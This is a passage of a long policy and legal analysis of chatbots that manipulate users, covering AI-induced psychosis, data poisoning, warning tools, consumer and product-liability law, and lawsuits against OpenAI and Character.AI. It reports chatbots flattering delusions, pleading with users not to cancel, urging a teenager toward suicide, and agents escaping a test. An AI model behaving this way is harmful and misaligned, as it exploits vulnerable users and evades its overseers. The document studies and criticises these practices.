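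The study found 49 documented cases. Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat* reports that about half of the people had earlier mental health conditions, while HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis Raises New Questions for National Security* reports that most did. A leading explanation is a feedback loop, in which the chatbot agrees with a strange belief and the user returns with a stronger version of it. The evidence is too limited to show how common the problem is or whether chatbots cause it.

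HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis*, an article by an emergency physician, describes a 19-year-old who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had told his chatbot that he was an assassin, and it had replied, "I'm impressed… You're different from the others."

Treyger and colleagues considered harm to whole populations and harm to chosen individuals. In the most extreme mass scenario, AI would delude one group into destroying another, as happened without AI in the Rwandan genocide. They thought this was unlikely and that a modest rise in murders, suicides and other violence was more plausible. They also judged that near-term cases would probably be limited in number and not affect people in critical security jobs. The feedback loop supports this judgment, because it requires sustained conversation and seems to work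 best on people who are already vulnerable.

An adversary could try to poison a model's training data, and the study suggests that controlling 0.1% of the data might be enough to make a model produce false information or gibberish. Making it cultivate one particular delusion in millions of people would be much harder.

According to the study, an adversary who targets a single intelligence officer is a greater concern. The attacker might cut the officer off from friends, fill their social media feed with conspiracy theories and encourage them to use a chatbot more and more. It also describes a greater danger from future AI systems that are much better at reinforcing beliefs, whether because an adversary exploits them or because their own goals are faulty.

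This was a sober answer to a frightening question, but it also shows that the security approach puts people who pose a security risk first. A delusion becomes a security matter if the person has a clearance or goes to a castle armed with a crossbow. For the others among the 49, the useful responses are treatment and a safer product. Some of the study's recommendations would support this, such as having doctors ask patients about heavy AI use.

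### Remedies, and what is missing

Account bans are quick but easy to get around. OpenAI first wrote about the Stop News operation in October 2024, and a year later it was banning more accounts that produced content for it. The people behind the operation were also using other companies' AI tools. An attacker can avoid providers altogether by running an openly available model on private computers.

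Sanctions freeze a target's assets and forbid business with it. In December 2024, the US Treasury sanctioned a Moscow organisation that had built its own server for AI tools so that foreign hosting companies couldn't block it. The sanctions probably have little effect on people who keep no money in the West, though they may deter those people's suppliers.

Governments can also restrict apps that a foreign adversary controls. The American law used against TikTok, which the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025, covers large services on which users see content from other users. It therefore would not seem to cover a chatbot that a foreign intelligence service built to befriend soldiers, if the conversations stayed private. The armed forces could still ban the app from their own devices.

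Hardening a system means making it more difficult to attack, for example by filtering propaganda out of training data or teaching a model to ignore planted instructions. Governments can try to do something similar for people. In a law for the 2021 fiscal year, Congress told the Pentagon to train troops and their families about foreign influence campaigns.

None of these remedies compensates the victim. If planted reviews led the woman who couldn't sleep to spend $400 on a supplement, a security team would remove the reviews and block the accounts, but she wouldn't get her money back, and nobody would have to tell her what had happened. By contrast, when the authorities treated the NEI Webworld scheme as fraud, one of the culprits had to pay restitution.

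The procedure also creates no duty to the individual user. Security agencies protect the country and providers protect their services, and either may decide that one person's loss is too small to pursue. A company could have an excellent threat team and still sell a chatbot that uses emotional appeals to keep people from leaving.

### Tools that warn the user

Software that issues warnings during a conversation comes closer to protecting individuals. Smith and colleagues built an interface that labels the manipulative tactic in each reply, highlights the wording and explains what hidden incentive it might serve. It is also called DISARM but is unrelated to the catalogue. In their experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a model with a harmful hidden objective. Those who saw the warnings moved 78% less towards that objective than those who didn't.

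Short warnings seem to work best. Twelve people tried an early version with a panel that listed every tactic detected so far. They mostly ignored the panel because it was overwhelming, and preferred the small labels under each message. One had felt that the chatbot "was trying to push me, but I didn't know how", and the labels made this clearer.

The model in the main experiment was always manipulative, so the result doesn't show how often the tool would raise false alarms about an honest chatbot, or whether people would start to distrust good advice.

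Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested AI Watchdog, a tool that uses an animated dog to warn people when a chatbot is manipulating them. The warnings cut the share of steered recommendations that people followed from 72% to 54%. A version that also made people write a response did no better, at 63%. Briefing people about dark patterns beforehand did not clearly reduce the share, but the trial had about 30 people in each group and could easily have missed a modest benefit.

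The successful warnings did not make people better at pointing out manipulation. People most often flagged replies in which the chatbot pretended to have human feelings or experiences, but they still followed 73% of the advice in those replies. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people recognized that an assistant was steering their shopping but still often chose the product it was promoting.

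Noticing manipulation and resisting it seem to be separate abilities. A company may show in its defense that a user noticed its chatbot's manipulation, but that doesn't show the user was unaffected.

It is also unclear who would supply these tools, because a company that profits from steering its users has no reason to warn them. An independent tool has to read users' private conversations. Poonsiriwong and colleagues used an openly available model partly so that a future version could run on the user's own computer.

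### Objections to the security approach

In the 1990s, the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues developed a theory of securitisation. On their account, an issue becomes a security issue when someone presents it as a threat to the survival of something valuable and an audience accepts the claim. Acceptance then justifies exceptional measures, such as secrecy or skipping the usual debate. Wæver thought it was generally better to return issues to ordinary politics.

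Writing about influence campaigns often uses the language of security. Lin (2021), a Stanford security scholar, told a US House subcommittee that information warfare was "every bit as much an existential threat" to American democracy as any military one. Elsewhere, such campaigns have led to exceptional measures. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies reported a coordinated TikTok campaign for the leading candidate. The ruling voided millions of votes, although nobody had established how many the campaign had changed.

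Calling manipulation a security problem need not lead to drastic measures. Lin argued that the Pentagon was badly placed to defend the public against influence campaigns, and recommended that it support civics education for troops, their families and the wider public. Yin and Heng, who ask what it means to "securitize the mind", propose technical standards and school curricula. Governments could also require evidence that manipulation works before adopting such measures. One reason for calm is that eight weeks of hidden argument by a chatbot moved opinion by about one percentage point.

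Free speech sets another limit, at least in the United States. In 1965, the Supreme Court ruled that the post office could not withhold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The Pentagon also forbids information operations aimed at American audiences, and Lin notes that this seems to rule out even operations meant to protect them. Foreign and domestic messages also overlap. Russian media and an American radio show both spread the claim that left-wing activists had provoked the 2021 attack on the Capitol. Suppressing it at home would conflict with the First Amendment even if the claim was false.

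Governments can avoid much of this difficulty by exposing who is speaking instead of judging what they say. If a government reveals that a journalist is an invented persona, people can still repeat the journalist's arguments. Private companies can also ban accounts, because the First Amendment restricts only the government. But a ban may create a constitutional problem if officials pressured the company into it.

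American courts usually prefer that bad speech be answered with more speech. Lin quotes Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1927 that repression is justified only in an emergency, when there is no time to expose falsehoods through discussion. More speech works less well against a chatbot, since nobody else is in the conversation to answer it.

The agencies that defend people against manipulation may also want to use it. Yin and Heng report that a Pentagon office has begun developing "cognitive warfare capabilities", which it expects to have in three to five years. They also report that China's army has made influencing public opinion a strategic priority. Lin was "very uneasy" about deception by the American government, but recommended a permanent unit that would combine psychological operations with hacking.

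An agency of this kind has a reason to keep quiet about any weakness it could exploit. Computer security has the same problem, and American agencies have a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for their own use. But nobody can repair a habit of trusting people who seem to like you the way a company can repair a software flaw it knows about. It would be safer to give the defensive work to bodies that run no operations, as Waltzman wanted for the proposed centre of excellence.

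Training people to resist manipulation also makes them responsible for resisting it. That is reasonable for intelligence officers, who know they are targets and whose employer can pay for the training, but much less so for a lonely person talking to a companion app at night. The AI Watchdog trial also gives little reason to think a briefing would help that person. Email providers filter out most scams before customers see them, rather than relying on customers to recognise every one. The equivalent for a companion app would be to stop it from pleading with users, though a company that profits from the pleading may not do this unless it is forced to.

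## Treating it as a consumer protection problem

Consumer protection law can force a company to give up a profitable design. It already covers chatbots, because the main statutes apply to almost anything a business does to its customers, whatever technology it uses. EPIC, a US privacy group, writes in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, "No law has an AI exemption." An agency can also act when there is no attacker, and it doesn't have to prove hostile intent.

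To see how the law might apply, suppose a companion app costs $20 a month. A subscriber tells the chatbot that she wants to cancel. It begs her not to, saying that it will be lonely and that everything they have shared will be gone for good. In fact, the company keeps her chat history for a year and would restore it if she came back. She pays for three more months.

### Is the plea deceptive?

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and every state has a broadly similar consumer protection law. A 1983 policy statement sets out three things the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show to prove deception.

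There must be a representation, an omission or a practice. The chatbot made two statements, one about loneliness and one about the shared history, and left out that the company would lose $20 a month. It probably doesn't help the company that a model wrote the words and no employee read them. In 2024, Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own wrong advice about refunds, but the tribunal made the airline pay.

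The statement must also be likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably. The claim about the history easily meets this test, because a sensible customer has no reason to doubt it. The claim about loneliness is harder to fit, because the company would argue that no reasonable adult thinks a program gets lonely, and would point to an on-screen notice that the companion isn't a real person. But when a company targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would see the claim, and a thirteen-year-old might well believe the chatbot.

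Finally, the statement must be material, meaning likely to affect what people do about the product. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material. The company's own figures could also prove it, if fewer people cancelled when the chatbot pleaded than when it didn't. The FTC doesn't have to show that this subscriber believed the chatbot or lost money.

An agency would therefore have a good case about the chat history. If the chatbot had mentioned only its loneliness, the case would be much weaker, and if it had just hinted at something she would miss, there might be no false statement to prosecute.

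### Is it unfair?

The unfairness test doesn't require a false statement. Since 1994, the FTC Act has defined an unfair practice as one that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

The subscriber lost $60. The FTC can treat a small loss to many people as a substantial injury, so it would add up what the pleading cost all the subscribers. But under its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, emotional harm alone is not ordinarily enough, so the FTC would be unlikely to find substantial injury to a free user who felt guilty and stayed for another half-minute.

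The company's best argument is that she could have avoided the loss by pressing the cancel button in the settings. The agency could reply that the pleading affected her ability to make that choice. The 1980 statement gives some support for this reply, since it lists undue influence over highly susceptible buyers as an example of unfairness and mentions the sale of fake cures to cancer patients. A lonely subscriber is a less obvious case than a cancer patient, so the agency would want evidence about who uses the app and how attached they become.

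The comparison of costs and benefits would probably favour the agency. Some people enjoy a companion that expresses strong feelings, but the company could keep that feature and still have the companion accept a cancellation as politely as the wellness app Flourish accepted goodbyes.

The FTC also has a simpler option for subscriptions. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 requires companies that charge people automatically online to provide a simple way to stop the charges. If customers go to the chatbot to cancel and it responds with pleas to stay, the FTC can argue that the method isn't simple, without having to decide what a reasonable person believes about a program's feelings. The FTC tried to add more detailed requirements in its "click-to-cancel" rule, but a federal appeals court struck the rule down on procedural grounds in July 2025.

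### The European test

National authorities and courts apply the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It forbids misleading practices, aggressive practices, and other practices that fall short of professional diligence and distort what consumers decide. It also blacklists some practices as always unfair, so an authority doesn't have to prove their effect.

The usual test is how a practice affects the average consumer, who is assumed to be reasonably well informed, observant and careful. This is a somewhat idealised person, although in a 2024 case about an Italian lender the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can affect the average consumer's decisions. If a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group who are vulnerable because of illness, age or credulity, and the trader could reasonably foresee this, the test uses the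 average member of that group instead. The directive doesn't list loneliness as a cause of vulnerability, but an authority might argue that a company selling a companion for lonely people can foresee how a plea will affect them.

The ban on aggressive practices suits the subscriber's case better than the American deception test because it can apply even if everything the chatbot says is true. It covers undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power over consumers to pressure them in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. A court judging whether a practice is aggressive also considers whether the trader put up disproportionate barriers to ending a contract.

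One item on the blacklist bars a trader from explicitly telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if they don't buy. A chatbot that says it will cease to exist if the user cancels is making much the same appeal, but a court might refuse to apply the ban because the chatbot isn't the trader and has no livelihood.

European law may also help people who pay nothing. The directive protects "transactional decisions", which the European Commission interpreted in its 2021 guidance to include a decision to keep using an online service. Continuing a conversation for another half a minute could count as such a decision under that interpretation, though an authority would still have to show that the pressure was serious enough.

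The Commission is preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with dark patterns and addictive design more directly. Its October 2024 review of existing law estimated that harmful online practices cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year. It consulted the public from July to October 2025 and scheduled a formal proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text, which often takes more than a year, and companies usually get further time to comply. For now, regulators have to handle complaints under the 2005 directive.

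### Building a case

The easiest evidence to collect is what the company told the public. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), found that Replika introduced itself to new users as "a companion that truly cares". When the researchers told Meta's chatbot that they had a secret to share, it promised to keep it, even though companies' staff may read users' conversations. An investigator can record a promise like that in a few minutes and check it against the company's privacy policy.

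Internal documents can show what the company knew and whether a design worked. When the FTC sued Amazon over its Prime subscription, it learned that employees had called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. The equivalent for a chatbot might be a test that compared cancellation rates with and without the chatbot pleading with users to stay.

Agencies can demand such documents before they sue. In June 2026, New York's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena covering advertising, user engagement and retention, health data, children and older people, and the policies that govern its models, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*. New York and California were leading the multistate investigation. OpenAI told reporters it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition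 of State Attorneys General* (2026).

The FTC had used a different power in September 2025, when its commissioners voted 3–0 to send orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. According to the FTC's announcement, the companies had to explain how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm to children before and after release. These are good questions for a manipulation case, but the orders relied on Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which authorizes wide-ranging studies without a specific law enforcement purpose.

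The inquiry has apparently not yet led to a published report. That would not be unusual, because the FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024. Of the five apps that pleaded with departing users in the researchers' audit, only Character.AI belongs to a company in the inquiry. The inquiry leaves out PolyBuzz and Talkie, which pleaded most often.

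State officials acted somewhat more broadly in December 2025, when a bipartisan group of Attorneys General wrote to 13 companies, including the makers of Chai and Replika, about sycophantic and delusional replies. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (Iowa Attorney General, 2025) describes the letter as a demand for more quality control and other safeguards. The letter has no legal force by itself, but it makes it harder for the companies to say later that nobody had warned them.

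### A checklist of 37 designs

An investigator also needs to know what to look for. Joshi and colleagues went through hundreds of existing lists of dark patterns from websites, games and other technologies, picked out 37 patterns that could apply to chatbots, and sorted them into five groups. The table gives an example from each group, with a judgement about how it would fare under the American tests.

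| Group | Example | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting data and memory | A chatbot promises to keep a secret that staff can read | **Good:** the promise is false and may persuade people to share more |
| Misleading information | An app offers stressed users a companion that "truly cares" | **Mixed:** a court may regard it as ordinary sales talk |
| Engagement at the expense of autonomy | A reply ends with a teaser for the next one | **Poor:** there may be no false claim, and most users lose only time |
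| False emotional connection | A companion pleads with users or shames them for leaving | **Mixed:** depends on a false statement or a loss of money |
| Pressure to pay | Replika sent blurred "romantic selfies" that the user then couldn't open without upgrading | **Good:** the app offered something it didn't deliver |

The list works well as a set of tests to run on a product, but a match doesn't prove that a company broke the law. Joshi and colleagues define dark patterns from the user's point of view, and they note that this includes harms consumer law may not cover. Some of their examples are also mild and would be easy to challenge in court. When a user asked for furniture advice, ChatGPT and Claude asked for the room's dimensions, and Joshi and colleagues classify this as getting people to disclose too much.

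Other entries are warnings about the future. Joshi and colleagues had no evidence that companies were advertising to users at vulnerable moments, or that any had threatened to erase a companion's memory unless the user paid.

They also found that different services use different patterns, even though chatbots' replies are partly unpredictable. If a company blames the model, a rival with a similar model and better behaviour suggests that the company had a choice.

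### The eight state suits against OpenAI

The largest test of this approach so far began on 14 October 2026, when Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares the complaints and reports that the states used the same outside lawyers and that the complaints share long identical passages.

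The states mainly accuse OpenAI of saying its products were safe when they were not. They list things that made the company look careful, including its nonprofit origins, the app's age rating, and an unkept promise to spend more of its computing power on safety research. They contrast these with cases in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged suicide or violence, gave dangerous medical advice or fed delusions. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

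The states cite manipulation mostly as evidence. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states point to some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as signs that OpenAI was working to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependence. AsiaOne reports that Arizona also says ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities.

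This is a sensible way to plead the case, since a false claim about safety is easier to prove than a plan to make people dependent. OpenAI has said that it didn't intend the sycophancy of its April 2025 update, so to prove a plan, the states would need internal documents that contradict that denial. To prove that OpenAI misled people about safety, they need only its public statements and evidence that the product was less safe than OpenAI claimed.

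The suits rely mainly on general consumer statutes. Nebraska is suing under its Consumer Protection Act, its Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act and its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). The last deals with the design of online services for children. Montana adds claims under state privacy law. Iowa alleges consumer fraud and has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

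The states suing OpenAI want it to give up its profits from child users, in addition to penalties and safeguards, according to 1430 KASI's *Eight States File Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). Those profits may be hard to calculate because OpenAI's ability to tell which users are children is disputed.

OpenAI has responded that it already protects young people. In August 2026, it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger protections around subjects such as suicide. The states' evidence may all predate that release. OpenAI also says that teenagers use ChatGPT mostly for learning and for under 15 minutes a day on average. That is a fair reply to a charge of addictive design, although an average can hide a small number of very heavy users. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

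*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* reports that the company's statement also mentions break reminders. Joshi and colleagues had used one of these reminders as an example of a dark pattern. It suggested a pause after a long session, but the option to keep chatting was a large black button, while the option to leave was small text reading "This was helpful". The states may be able to use OpenAI's safeguards as evidence against it.

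When announcing her suit, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the technology's benefits, and replied that attorneys general refuse to, according to Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*. An unfairness test that weighs benefits does allow some harm, but it compares the harm and benefit of a particular practice, such as flattering a user who is losing touch with reality. OpenAI therefore couldn't pass the test just by showing that ChatGPT is useful overall.

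Other states have gone further or in different directions. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally in June 2026, combining its consumer statute with claims such as negligence and public nuisance. It alleged that OpenAI had built ChatGPT to act as a "friend, ally, collaborator, or even romantic partner" to increase engagement and subscriptions, according to Shanley's *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman*. In September, it asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing its product without safety measures approved by a third party, as Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026) reports. California's November suit has little to do with manipulation, since it concerns agents that escaped from a test and OpenAI's assurances about its controls. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties,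 and Other Equitable Relief* uses the same basic idea, that a company misled the public about safety.

The states have reason to hope for a settlement. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add protections for children on Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by nearly every state. But 42 attorneys general had sued Meta in 2023, while eight, seven of them Republicans, filed the October suits.

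In *Retention of Special Counsel*, the Iowa Attorney General also asked for permission to pay the state's outside lawyers a share of any winnings. This arrangement lets a small state sue a rich company without risking its budget. It may also give the lawyers more reason to pursue money than changes to the chatbot.

### What a court can order

An injunction is the most direct remedy for manipulation because it can change what the chatbot does. It needs to be specific, since an order to "stop manipulating users" would invite years of argument. A court could instead require the companion app's chatbot to answer any request to cancel with a link to the cancellation page and no appeal to the user's feelings. The agency could then check compliance with a few hundred simulated users, much as the researchers audited companion apps.

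Amazon's settlement with the FTC in September 2025 included $1.5 billion in refunds for Prime customers and a $1 billion penalty. The FTC could get both partly because it had invoked the 2010 law on online subscriptions. In cases that rest on Section 5 alone, the FTC lost its quickest way of recovering consumers' money in a 2021 Supreme Court decision, and it generally can't get a penalty for a first offence. State attorneys general often can get such a penalty, which is one reason their suits matter.

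Courts and agencies can also make a company delete data, or even models trained on it. In 2021, the FTC required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition models built with users' pictures, because the company had misled users about how it used the pictures. Deletion could suit the claims about children's data. It is a blunter remedy for manipulation, because the people it is meant to protect may be attached to the model. Joshi and colleagues quote one user who called OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o "a slow motion death of a 2-year bond".

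### Working out a penalty

Civil penalties can be far larger than refunds, but the total depends heavily on what counts as one violation. Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act allows up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). The violation must be wilful, but the state does not have to prove hostile intent. Under the Act, wilful means that the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive or unfair.

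Suppose 10,000 subscribers in Florida tell the companion chatbot in a year that they want to cancel. It sends pleas to 37% of them, about the average for the five apps in the audit. At two pleas each, 3,700 people receive 7,400 pleas.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to use the design | 1 | $10,000 |
| Each day the design was in use | 365 | $3.65 million |
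| Each customer who received a plea | 3,700 | $37 million |
| Each plea | 7,400 | $74 million |

The Act doesn't define what counts as one violation, so the two sides would argue about it. Courts elsewhere have sometimes counted individual messages. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalties were $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations, most of them printed or online materials that reached patients and doctors. Under that approach, an agency would want the chatbot's logs to count exactly how many pleas it sent. Judges can also set penalties well below the maximum.

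Suppose one in ten of the 3,700 customers stayed an extra month because of the pleading, paying a total of $7,400. A company that expected only to refund this money would lose nothing by trying, but a penalty of even 1% of the $37 million would cost it fifty times what it gained.

### Where the approach falls short

Consumer law applies only when a business deals with a customer, so it doesn't cover foreign agencies or a hobbyist who writes a cruel AI character and charges nothing for it. The service that hosts the character may still be responsible, but the case would concern what the service promised or failed to prevent.

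Consumer protection law mostly doesn't cover political persuasion either. If a chatbot talks someone out of voting for a candidate, that person hasn't bought anything, and the free speech limits on security agencies also apply to consumer agencies. An agency would have a stronger case if the company had advertised the chatbot as neutral while instructing it to favour one side. The agency could then prosecute the false advertising without taking a position on the candidate.

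Some injuries are also hard to price. The states allege harm to users' critical thinking, and a refund cannot replace the friendships a person may lose by spending every evening with a chatbot. Lawyers therefore tend to lead with deaths, bad medical advice and lost money. Subtler manipulation may become background in cases about something else, as it has in the October suits.

Enforcement is slow as well. OpenAI's sycophantic update was in use for less than a week in April 2025, and the eight states sued almost eighteen months later. The law allows action against a practice that is only likely to cause injury, and courts can grant temporary injunctions. But agencies usually learn about a problem with a chatbot from complaints, and people who have been manipulated seldom realise it.

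Another weakness of deception cases is that they depend on what the company promised. OpenAI has published a great deal about safety, and the states have used much of it against the company. An agency would have a weaker deception case against the maker of a small companion app that promises nothing, or that warns in its terms of service that the chatbot may be manipulative. The law against misleading omissions helps a little, and an unfairness claim doesn't require a promise, but lawyers may still advise companies to say less about safety. Requiring companies to publish their safety policies would counter this.

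### Federal pressure on the states

The states' role is also politically contested. Some AI companies and their supporters in Washington want a single national policy, because fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow and one large state can end up setting policy for the rest. State officials reply that Congress has passed little to replace the laws it would remove.

In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. When the idea returned that November, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it, as Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws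 that require AI models to alter truthful outputs.

An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and most of the laws in the October suits are hard to describe as AI laws. Nebraska's Consumer Protection Act, for example, also applies to car dealers. The order is a greater threat to new state rules written for chatbots, such as a ban on pleading with users who want to leave. A state could defend such a ban on the grounds that it doesn't require the chatbot to alter a truthful output, since a program doesn't feel lonely when a user leaves.

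Federal enforcement can also shrink without any change in the law. In December 2025, the FTC cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews, after the administration told it to review past cases that might burden AI innovation.

Children have more political protection than adults. The executive order called on Congress to override state AI laws other than those on child safety, and most of the publicity around the October suits was about teenagers. An adult who pays for three more months because a chatbot said it would be lonely may have to rely on the older, general statutes for some time.

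## Treating it as a product safety problem

When a chatbot's manipulation injures or kills someone, the victim or the family can sue the company without waiting for an agency to act. They usually argue that the chatbot is a defective product, like a car with bad brakes. This argument works well for manipulation that nobody planned, because a court can find a design dangerous whatever its makers intended.

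In the United States, the rules come mostly from state tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Plaintiffs usually combine claims of design defect, failure to warn and negligence. They can often bring the first two under strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm a defective product causes even if the company took reasonable care.

### One design choice under three tests

Suppose an app lets people role-play with fictional characters, and a user tells one of them, a medieval queen, that he wants to die. The character stays in its role and answers as a queen might. A safer app would break character, say that it is a program and give the number of a crisis line.

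In many states, a plaintiff who claims a design defect has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. California makes this easier for plaintiffs, because once they show that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what users would have lost. Plaintiffs can also try to show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

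It is easy to show that a safer design was feasible, since Character.AI added a pop-up with a crisis line in October 2024. Federal courts generally don't accept a later improvement as proof of a defect, but California courts let juries hear about one in strict liability cases.

The downside of a detector depends on how many people it wrongly flags. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the role-play app has a million weekly users and the same rate, 1,500 of them are at risk. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would interrupt 1,350 people who may need help and 9,985 who don't.

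About seven in eight interruptions would therefore be mistakes. That is tolerable if an interruption is two sentences and a phone number. If the app called the police instead, nearly 10,000 mistakes a week would be a strong argument against the design. The company could also argue that people write dark fiction for good reasons, or that a lonely user might feel rejected by the interruption. So a plaintiff's lawyer needs to choose the alternative design carefully.

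To prove failure to warn, the family must show that the company knew or should have known of a danger that users wouldn't recognise, and that an adequate warning would have prevented the harm. Parents who read a notice that the characters are fictional might still not know that a character may stay in role when a child talks about suicide. But a better notice might not have helped the child. A chatbot's suicide threat frightened one of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees even though she knew the chatbot wasn't a person.

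Negligence concerns the company's conduct. The family must show that the company owed a duty of care, did less than a reasonable company would have done, and thereby caused the harm. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test of reasonable care as an inequality. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the safeguard costs $500,000 a year, including the annoyance to users. American transport officials value preventing one death at about $13 million when they assess safety rules. On those figures, the company should adopt the safeguard if it has even a 4% chance of preventing a death each year.

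Juries rarely do this calculation. They are more likely to be swayed by evidence that managers released a product after staff warned about a danger. OpenAI, for example, released its sycophantic update after some testers said the model felt off.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker, its two founders and Google in October 2024, after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out her allegations, which the judge had to accept as true at that stage.

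Sewell began using the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters based on the television series Game of Thrones, and wrote in his journal that he couldn't go a day without one of them. That character asked him to stay faithful to it. He became withdrawn and quit his basketball team. His therapist, who didn't know about the app, blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and told the character that he could come home to it right away. The character urged him to, and moments later he took his own life.

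The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. In May 2025 she let most of it continue.

Courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products, so Conway ruled that Garcia could not bring a product claim over what the characters expressed. But Garcia could bring one over defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, the human mannerisms built into the characters, and the lack of a way to report problems or exclude indecent content. Conway relied partly on a Florida ruling that treated the Lyft app as a product in a case where it had allegedly distracted a driver who hit someone.

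Lawyers disagree about this part of the ruling. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, a practice guide, the court treated the chatbot as a consumer product, at least for claims about its design. An article on Mondaq, a legal news site, describes the question as still open. The first reading is closer to what Conway wrote, though a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

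The defendants also argued that the US First Amendment protected the characters' output as speech. Conway agreed that they could rely on their users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". Her reason was that the defendants had compared it with video games and social media without explaining why words assembled by a language model express anything. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves a decision to an AI tool.

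Conway dismissed the claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia, partly because its conduct was directed at her son. She allowed the negligence claims to proceed, along with a claim under Florida's consumer protection law based on characters that insisted they were real people.

After the ruling, the plaintiff still had to prove that the design was defective and that it caused Sewell's death, and the defendants could raise the speech defence again with better arguments.

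On 7 January 2026, a court filing showed that Garcia had settled with all the defendants. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC17 News, which could not immediately obtain the terms. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen it. The families avoided years of litigation, but later plaintiffs got no verdict or appeal ruling to rely on.

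### The suits against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. According to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*, their claims include strict liability and negligence for both design and warnings, wrongful death, and violation of California's Unfair Competition Law.

According to Fortune (2025), Adam first used ChatGPT for homework help and later confided in it about his mental health. He mentioned suicide 213 times, and the chatbot mentioned it 1,275 times. It sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content.

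The 377 flags may be the most useful figure for a design claim because they suggest that OpenAI already had a working detector. The Raines' alternative design could then be as simple as having the flags interrupt the conversation. They asked the court to order something close to this, along with age checks and parental controls.

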